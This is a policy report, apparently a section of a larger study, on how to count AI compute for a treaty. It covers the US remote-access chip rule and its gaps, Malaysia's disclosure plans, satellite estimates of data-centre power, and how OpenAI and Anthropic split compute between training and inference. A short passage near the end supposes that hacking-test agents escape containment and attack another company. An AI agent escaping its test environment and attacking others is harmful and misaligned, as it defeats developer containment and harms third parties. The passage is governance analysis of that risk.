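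BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres" to stop a provider from dividing a large rental among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A digital connection is enough for facilities to count as linked. A Chinese firm could still rent small amounts from several unconnected providers. This would hardly work for training one large model, but the firm could use the rented chips to run many copies of a trained model.

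The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts giving restricted companies access above the limit, even if it took no part in the original import. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already described limits on remote access as a move from blocking shipments to managing the use of compute over time. This makes enforcement harder because the tenants using a single shipment of chips can change every month.

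BIS also relies on an older test, which covers a Chinese company that uses more than 50% of a data centre's compute. The new test resembles a threshold count and the older one a share count, and they give very different results at a large site. A tenant at Nusajaya could use 290,000 H100e without passing the 50% mark, but would pass the new limit with fewer than 800. A firm that rented 49% of each of ten data centres would stay under the 50% mark at all of them. Nvidia's own policy is similar to the older test. It requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

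The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, so a Chinese firm may still rent chips in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this probably happens, but that Chinese firms prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. A treaty meant to count all the compute that a state's firms use would have to cover these data centres too.

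### Customer checks and the recommender exemption

The definition depends on someone knowing who the customers are. BIS requires chip sellers to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This gives sellers a strong reason to insist on an answer.

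BIS had used narrower customer checks before. In May 2025 it told suppliers to treat a cloud provider's training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for certain chip exports to China.

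Such checks work less well where a data centre provides only space and power, and tenants bring their own machines. The operator may know its tenant but not the tenant's customers. A company like Megaspeed could pass capacity on to Chinese firms in this way, and ChinaTalk expects some leakage through intermediaries to continue.

The exemption for recommender systems could be a larger gap. A data centre needs no licence if restricted companies use its chips only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Generating new content does not qualify. ByteDance's main business is recommending videos, so it could plausibly claim the exemption for some of its chips in Johor. Checking whether the same chips also train a language model would require the operator's or tenant's records, and ChinaTalk notes that BIS is left to interpret the exemption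 and check compliance. Any treaty that exempted harmless uses would face the same problem, and the operator would probably be less cooperative.

The rule's most useful provision for measuring chip stocks requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of smuggling unusually high. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, provided the supplier reports each month on the product, its TPP, the quantity, the final destination and the companies involved. Over time, the licence applications and these reports should give Washington a fairly good record of new American chips in the five countries, though Malaysia would have to ask Washington for it.

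The exemption may also change who owns the chips in Malaysia. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the market to shift towards American companies and operators without Chinese ties. If they are right, the number of chips in Malaysia could keep growing while a larger share counted as American, whether classified by owner or by user.

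### Legal doubts and enforcement

BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It previously advised that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to control such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this history suggests that BIS once thought it needed new legislation. The law firm adds that the rule does not define "remote access" or the "significant" computing power for which existing data centres need a licence, although BIS seems to mean anything above the threshold.

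BIS also maintains that rentals to Chinese companies could already violate its regulations under the 50% test, which dates from 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The claims are not fully consistent with what BIS told operators in May 2026, which was that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

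At the start of December 2026, the rule had been in force for less than two weeks, so there was little enforcement to judge. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS had not named any criteria for granting one. The US government had blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several companies connected with Megaspeed. ChinaTalk doubted that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule firmly, partly because critics accused Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of stalling earlier action against smuggling.

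In ChinaTalk's model, about half the spread in the rule's predicted effect comes from uncertainty about how much of China's rented compute it would stop. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. This estimate covers only compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the abilities of China's AI models.

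### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia had collected little of the information needed to apply either rule of attribution. It required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centres name their end users, according to The Straits Times. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country. People in the industry estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market, but there was no official figure to check this against.

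On 12 November 2026, Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wanted to know who operated each site and which large cloud companies were behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). At that time, 55 of the 117 data-centre projects Malaysia had approved were operating.

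The plan had not become law by early December. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that the Digital Ministry expected to introduce its data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027, if the government approved it. The trade ministry had begun gathering information about customers but did not yet have details of those based in China, and it was waiting for the United States to explain its rule. Johari had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia had promised to tell operators not to serve the blacklisted firms.

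Malaysia has reason to track its AI chips for the United States as well as for itself. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions. A register that satisfied the United States might still be a poor basis for a treaty. Johari has said that the duty to disclose will cover only chips under American export controls, so a data centre full of Huawei chips would not have to report them. The reported number of imports would also increasingly exceed the number of installed chips unless the ministry subtracted those that were exported, moved or retired.

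Electricity figures could expose a large discrepancy, such as a site that imports 50,000 chips and draws almost no power, but they are less useful for counting chips. Epoch estimates that a megawatt at Nusajaya supports about 680 H100e in the first two buildings and about 1,300 in the newest four, so an inspector who knew only the power draw could be wrong by a factor of two.

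## Horinger and Colossus 2: estimating compute from power and satellite images

A data centre's electricity use is a rough guide to how many chips it holds, but outsiders can estimate how much electricity it is built to use. An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images to estimate the size of sites that its staff cannot enter.

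One of these is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has about 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, and about 81,000 H100e.

### From cooling towers to chips

The analysts first identify AI data centres by their cooling units with fans, row of backup generators and electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. At Horinger, builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. The North Zone never received the cooling that AI hardware needs, so the estimate covers only the West and South Zones.

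Next, the analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these features into the amount of heat the equipment can remove. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit document. Then

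IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives a figure of 286 MW for four heavily cooled buildings at Horinger, three of them in operation. As a check, Epoch's staff looked at the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), and the estimate lies between the two.

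A building with enough cooling may still have empty racks. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area. But that area is much larger than Huawei's campus, so Huawei's own occupancy rate could be quite different. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) counts 62 data-centre projects in the area at various stages, with owners that include China Mobile and two state banks. Huawei's three operating buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e if all their racks were full, and about 112 MW and 53,000 H100e if half were.

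The last step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead),

where the overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. Satellites cannot see the chips, so the analysts infer the type from what the owner was buying or making about three months before a building opened. For Horinger they arrive at roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the newer chips make up almost all of the 81,000.

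The dates also depend on inference. The estimate rose from 19,000 H100e in March 2026 to 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August, as two more buildings started up. The evidence that they had started was a finished structure, motion blur on the cooling fans and, at one of them, cars parked in front. A turning fan is good evidence that some servers are producing heat, but weak evidence of how many.

The analysts observe the buildings, the cooling units and the moving fans. They calculate the cooling capacity with a model they have tested, but they have to assume the occupancy rate and the type of chip. The chip type can matter most. With Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e. Assuming Huawei chips is fairly safe at Horinger, because Huawei is unlikely to fill its own campus with a competitor's products.

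It is much less safe when analysts are unsure who owns the site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another data centre in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. The H100e figure assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs. If ByteDance had managed to install Nvidia's newest chips instead, the site would have about 260,000 H100e and would look the same in satellite images.

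Official statistics provide a rough check on Epoch's estimate for Horinger. According to El Español, official documents put the AI computing power of the whole area at 146,000 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone is 160,000 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, or about half that at 16 bits. Huawei's campus would therefore exceed the area's total if the officials count 8-bit operations, but make up a little over half of it if they count 16-bit operations. The 16-bit reading fits better, as it did for China's national total, unless the documents date from before August, when the estimate for the campus doubled.

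### What a megawatt buys in Memphis

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed its chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes the numbers from SpaceX's S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. The filing lists about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in three batches, with about 830 MW of server power in total. Epoch adds 14% for other IT equipment to get 946 MW, and counts each chip as about 2.5 H100e to get 1.11 million H100e. It uses satellite evidence only as a check. The visible cooling would support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines, across the state border in Mississippi, about 900 MW.

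Those figures date from August 2026. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised them to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. The table gives the figures for both dates, with two other sites for comparison.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
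| Colossus 2, August | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 2, late November | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

In the August figures, Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute. In the November figures, it has 14% of the power and 5.5% of the compute. In both cases, Horinger looks about two and a half times as large relative to Colossus 2 when measured in megawatts as when measured in H100e.

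Nearly all of this difference comes from the chips. At Colossus 2, each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, needs about 2.15 kilowatts and provides 2.5 H100e. At Horinger, the average chip needs 1.5 kilowatts and provides about 0.7 H100e. Colossus 2 therefore uses about 40% more power per chip but provides about three and a half times the compute. Huawei relies on an older manufacturing process, which Epoch AI describes as "5–7 nm-class", and chips made this way use more energy per operation. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient.

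The analysts calculated Horinger's H100e from its power, using the specifications of the chips they believe are there, so the ratio of 480 H100e per megawatt largely reflects their assumptions and is not an independent finding. The ratios for the two Inner Mongolian sites differ by 17%, although both sites supposedly run on the 910C, and the few older chips at Horinger can explain only part of that difference. The real gap with Colossus 2 may be wider, since the 910C seems to fall short of its rated speed.

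Ranking American sites by power can also give the wrong order for compute. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses chips Amazon designed, has more power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but about a fifth less compute.

Growth in power does not measure growth in compute either. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Its power would then have doubled, while its compute would have risen by about three quarters. A treaty that tracked megawatts would therefore overstate the growth in compute.

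Even so, power estimates can expose a false claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt (1,000 MW). 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image published by Epoch's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The site got close to a gigawatt in June. Musk had a motive to exaggerate, whereas a state whose duties rose with its compute would want to understate its total. Cooling is weaker evidence against an understatement, because it limits how many chips can run but does not show how many are installed. A government accused of declaring too few chips could reply that its racks are still half empty, which might well be true at a new site.

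### National shares of electricity

The same distortion affects estimates for whole countries. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2024, and breaks this total down by country and region. The table compares the IEA's shares with two of the chip counts discussed earlier.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
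|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, 2024 | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| AI compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| AI supercomputers in H100e, March 2025 | about 80% | about 10% | about 5% (EU only) |

The United States is 1.8 times as large as China when measured by electricity, and about seven times as large when measured by AI compute since 2022. The two measures cover different periods, but the difference is too small to explain the fourfold discrepancy.

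Europe's share of data-centre electricity is about three times the European Union's share of the supercomputer list. Ordinary data centres probably explain a good part of the difference. Most of the world's servers store files, process payments and run websites, and the IEA's electricity total includes all of them. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, while the total for all data centres grew by 17%, to 485 TWh. Unless ordinary data centres used less electricity in 2025 than in 2024, AI-focused ones can have used at most 0.17 / 0.50, or about a third, of the 2024 total. The national electricity shares for 2024 are therefore mainly shares of ordinary computing, which is spread more evenly around the world than AI.

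Chip efficiency accounts for much of the rest, though the national difference must be smaller than the one between Horinger and Colossus 2, because the United States also has older chips and China has many from Nvidia. For illustration, if AI used a third of data-centre electricity in the United States and a sixth in China, and American chips did twice as much per unit of energy, the United States would have 1.8 × 2 × 2 = 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. That is the ratio between 72% and 10%. Other combinations would fit equally well, but these assumptions are not extreme.

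Idle capacity matters more for a count of megawatts than for the IEA's electricity figures, because an empty rack uses hardly any electricity. Idle capacity can be large, since the IEA notes that operators fill their data centres gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. In China, the shortage of chips adds to the idle capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, China can build the shell of a one-gigawatt data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. A count of capacity that included such buildings would overstate China's compute even more than a count of electricity does.

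Power consumption depends on how hard the chips work, which also distorts estimates of how many a state has. Epoch AI puts the average draw of AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity. If two states had the same number of chips, but one ran them at 80% and the other at 60%, the first would appear to have a third more.

Electricity is harder to defend as a measure because the national totals are unreliable. McCarthy, writing for Canary Media, reports the Energy Institute's estimate that American data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, almost 40% of the world total. This implies a world total close to 800 TWh, far above the IEA's 485. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* gives a third set of figures, from a think tank called the International Data Center Authority, with 256 TWh for the United States and 74.4 for China. The American total is 3.4 times the Chinese one,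 nearly twice the ratio in the IEA's figures for 2024. The definitions probably differ, and negotiators would have to agree on one before they could use any of these numbers.

China would have good reason to object to this measure, because it would take on heavier duties even if its share of AI chips did not change. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data-centre electricity use will rise by about 170% in China and 130% in the United States between 2024 and 2030. If world use reaches the 950 TWh that the IEA forecasts, China's share would grow to about 29% while the American share stayed near 45%.

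### How many sites the directory misses

Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its directory held 45% of the world's operating AI compute in early November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. By the end of that month, the directory covered 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

The missing half may still be detectable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 MW at full size, with a lower bar outside the United States, and most sites must have opened in 2024 or later. A government with more analysts and its own satellites could look for smaller sites, so 45% is better read as the share a small institute has catalogued than as the most anyone could find.

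Small sites, however, are harder to track because they get less press coverage, leave a smaller mark on the landscape, look more like ordinary buildings and are much more numerous. They can still support large training runs. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100e for three months, which would need 27 MW with hardware like that at Colossus 2 and 67 MW with hardware like that at Horinger. Both figures are well below the directory's usual threshold, so a treaty that required detecting every run of that size could not rely on a list of giant campuses.

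Once analysts have found a site, their power estimates seem fairly accurate. In theory the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because, as TechSpot explains, the heat that the same equipment removes depends on fan speed. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In two cases its staff obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right. Where they had only another estimate for comparison, such as one calculated from the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for Horinger means roughly 120 to 240 MW.

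This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The staff adjusted the model after seeing how it performed on the reference cases, so errors at new sites could be larger. Most of the directory's sites are also in the United States, which publishes an unusual amount of paperwork. A data centre there with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which records the number of generators and the power of each. For the Stargate site in Abilene, the analysts had six separate sources, which put the total power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW. At Horinger, they had to rely on weaker evidence, such as a local government notice that a building had completed its acceptance filing.

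Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an absurd figure for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside, though one such building can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch's analysts expect fewer such buildings as chips run hotter. Until then, the method works less well for some companies than for others, which could bias a comparison between the states where those companies build.

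A foreign government could reproduce the power calculation more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method for calculating power but does not explain in detail how to analyse the imagery. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own satellite-based model. The IEA also tracks data centres by satellite, and found that the capacity of those designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Since several groups can do this work independently, a treaty body could compare their results for the same site. But even if the groups agreed on the site's power, their compute estimates could share an error if they all made the same guess about the chips.

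### Who is inside, and what they are doing

Several firms may rent halls in one building and share a cooling plant. An analyst can then measure the plant's capacity correctly but still be unable to divide it among the firms. Estimates also depend on how a site is defined. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner, usually when they are less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Some campuses would fall above or below a threshold for large data centres depending on that rule.

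The older Colossus 1 shows that a data center's user can change with little visible effect in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the facility's capacity, about 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* notes no major changes between February and a mid-June image, apart from some solar panels next to the facility. Analysts know about the new user because of the agreement, and if the companies had kept it secret, a count by user would have been wrong.

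Satellite images also cannot distinguish training from serving customers, so outsiders rely mostly on what operators disclose. VNET has said its Ulanqab campus handles work related to training, and local officials told El Español that more than 80% of Horinger's computing power serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away. A treaty body could not work out from either statement how many FLOP went into a particular model. An electricity meter would show how heavily a site was being used, but the IEA attributes large and rapid swings in power to both training and model use, so a swing alone would not identify a training run.

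## OpenAI's compute: training runs, experiments and inference

Unlike satellite images, company accounts can show how a developer divides its chips between training and other work. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because it has disclosed the power capacity it rents and journalists have obtained many of its spending figures. In 2024, the training runs that produced its released models accounted for about 7% of its compute spending. Measuring a state's largest training run is therefore very different from measuring its stock of chips.

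### The laboratories' share of the world total

In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the AI compute then in operation. Epoch AI based the estimate on the power capacity OpenAI reported, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and calculated how many of each type that capacity could support.

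A separate calculation from OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e. This matches the power-based estimate, which is reassuring because the second method relies on rental prices instead. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures include cooling and the rest of the building. If they do, the power-based estimate falls to just over 1 million H100e.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five laboratories, all American or owned by American companies.

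| Laboratory | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips go into service three months after sale, 16 million H100e were in operation and the five laboratories used 38% of them. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were in operation and the share is about 51%, or somewhat less, since a longer delay would also lower some of the laboratories' figures. The May article concluded that the five together probably use less than half, which seems likely but not certain.

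The rest goes to smaller developers, to firms that run models anyone can download, and to systems for biology, robotics and making images. Even Google and Meta use many of their chips for other work. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements. If the danger comes from the leading laboratories, more than half of the world's installed AI chips may be irrelevant to it.

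Within a few years, the leading companies could hold a much larger share of the world's compute, which would make a count of all chips a better measure of what they can do. The May article gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

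### Final runs, experiments and inference

The most complete breakdown of OpenAI's compute covers 2024 and is now out of date. Epoch AI produced it by combining press reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of the cost of training each released model.

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
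| Experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

A final training run produces the model a company releases. Before it, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. OpenAI probably spent most of its 2024 money for final runs on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the midpoints of those ranges and a little over $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $0.4 billion.

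The breakdown is uncertain because it rests on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter. OpenAI also spread its research compute costs over "multiple years", which Epoch's staff took to mean two. Spending on inference may have been higher than the table suggests. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, describes accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron that put OpenAI's 2024 cost of revenue at $2.65 billion. Cost of revenue is what a company spends on delivering its product, in this case largely inference.

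Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report that inference costs quadrupled that year, which would bring them to about $7.2 billion, and Zitron's accounts show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Either figure is about 45% of the $16.3 billion cloud bill, which is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion. OpenAI doesn't seem to expect inference to crowd out research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, the company projects spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training.

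Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The newest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before going public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. Free access to its chatbot Claude took up to another 7%, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

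| Developer and period | Inference for users | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66%, with internal use |

With changes this large in a single year, a treaty could not apply a fixed proportion to each state's stock of chips. It would need current figures from each developer, and Anthropic does not disclose how it assigns costs to categories.

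Final runs also took a small share of research compute spending at two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing in Hong Kong (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The final run's share of computing operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

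A follower might need fewer experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the pattern holds, counting only final runs would capture a larger share of a follower's effort than of a leader's.

### The largest run and the stock

How much of a stock does one very large run need? Grok 4's training, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the same assumptions as before, 40% utilisation and 90 days,

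number of H100s = 5 × 10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 160,000.

That is under 6% of China's stock of 2.8 million H100e (ChinaTalk's April estimate) and about 9% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. In principle, OpenAI's entire fleet could do the same work in just over eight days.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. At 10% utilisation, the run would need about 650,000 H100s, or 23% of the 2.8 million.

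The largest training run shows what a state's developers have already done. It is good evidence of ability, since they had to gather the chips, keep them working together for months and produce a usable model. But it is weak evidence of what they could do next, because a state with 2.8 million H100e and no large run on record might need only a few months to produce one.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Its stock of AI chips grew about four and a half times between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. A treaty that counted only the training compute of each developer's newest flagship model would have recorded a decline in OpenAI's contribution during the company's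 fastest expansion.

The stock of installed chips has the opposite problem, because it includes many chips that could not be used in a single training run. OpenAI rents its chips from several cloud companies at many sites, and half of them are used to serve users, so moving those to training would mean turning customers away. The chips in a national total are even more scattered than OpenAI's.

### Whether inference should count

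A treaty based on the stock of chips would include inference by default. This is desirable partly because a model can achieve more with more inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warns that rapid growth in inference after a model's release would derail governance by training-compute thresholds. Such growth would also make a downloaded model less valuable to a state with few chips to run it on, though a revised version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says only that the importance of such models would fall "somewhat".

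The stock of chips also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Suppose each copy writes 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour, and one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, as Corvino assumed for China. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could then run about 1.9 million copies. A larger model might need ten times as much hardware per copy, which would reduce the number to about 190,000. Both estimates are very rough, but the number of copies matters if the worry is AI systems doing research or breaking into computers on a large scale, and training compute doesn't measure it. Chips seem to be the constraint at present. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

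A third reason is that training itself now involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces whatever led to the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trained on every attempt, generation would account for 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, of the operations. If it trained on only one in ten, the share would be 2 / (2 + 0.6), or 77%. A rule that counted training but excluded inference could miss a quarter to three quarters of a run's operations, depending on how many attempts the developer discarded.

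*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* distinguishes inference for outside users from inference inside the laboratory as part of training. Researchers also use inference to run coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over many steps. This third use doesn't serve customers or directly train a model, but it may speed up the development of the next model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

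Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that if laboratories can do this freely while keeping performance the same, they should spend comparable amounts of compute on each. Its example uses an old statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model then took around 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much compute, so training and a year of inference used similar amounts. Under a treaty that counted only training, a developer could train a smaller model, make up the difference with more inference, and report less compute.

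### Harm from running models

Harm can also arise while models are running. For example, a developer could run 1,000 copies of a model as agents to test their hacking abilities, and the agents could escape the test and attack another company.

A register of training runs could list the model behind these agents, but it would not record how many copies the developer ran. If such an escape is possible, it would also be unwise to exempt inference inside laboratories just because no customer is exposed to it.

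The case gives less support to counting every chip. On the assumptions above, 1,000 agents need about 450 H100e, and even ten times that number of chips would be only 0.3% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. Many universities and medium-sized companies have that much hardware. The damage would probably depend much more on what the agents could do and how well the developer had contained them than on how many chips anyone had. A large stock would matter if such an attack involved millions of agents.

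### The case against counting it

Most inference handles ordinary requests. OpenAI has around a billion users, who mostly want help with writing, programming or homework. If a treaty counted the chips used to answer them, then of two states with equally capable laboratories, the one whose schools and hospitals had adopted AI more widely would have the heavier duties. Much of the use would also be attributed to the wrong state. When OpenAI answers a customer in Germany from a data centre in Texas, the chips count as American whether they are assigned by location, by owner or by the company running the model.

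OpenAI's models also run on chips that OpenAI does not control. Microsoft offers the models through its own cloud, and Epoch AI estimates that this might take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from this service. Both companies are American, but if the cloud provider were foreign, negotiators would have to decide whether the model's developer or the company running it counted as the user.

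A large national total could also hide the dangerous part of compute use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 would devote only 5–10% of its compute to running the AI systems that automate its research. This figure is a forecast and should carry little weight. Still, if the use that worries negotiators most takes a tenth of one company's chips, it would barely affect a national total.

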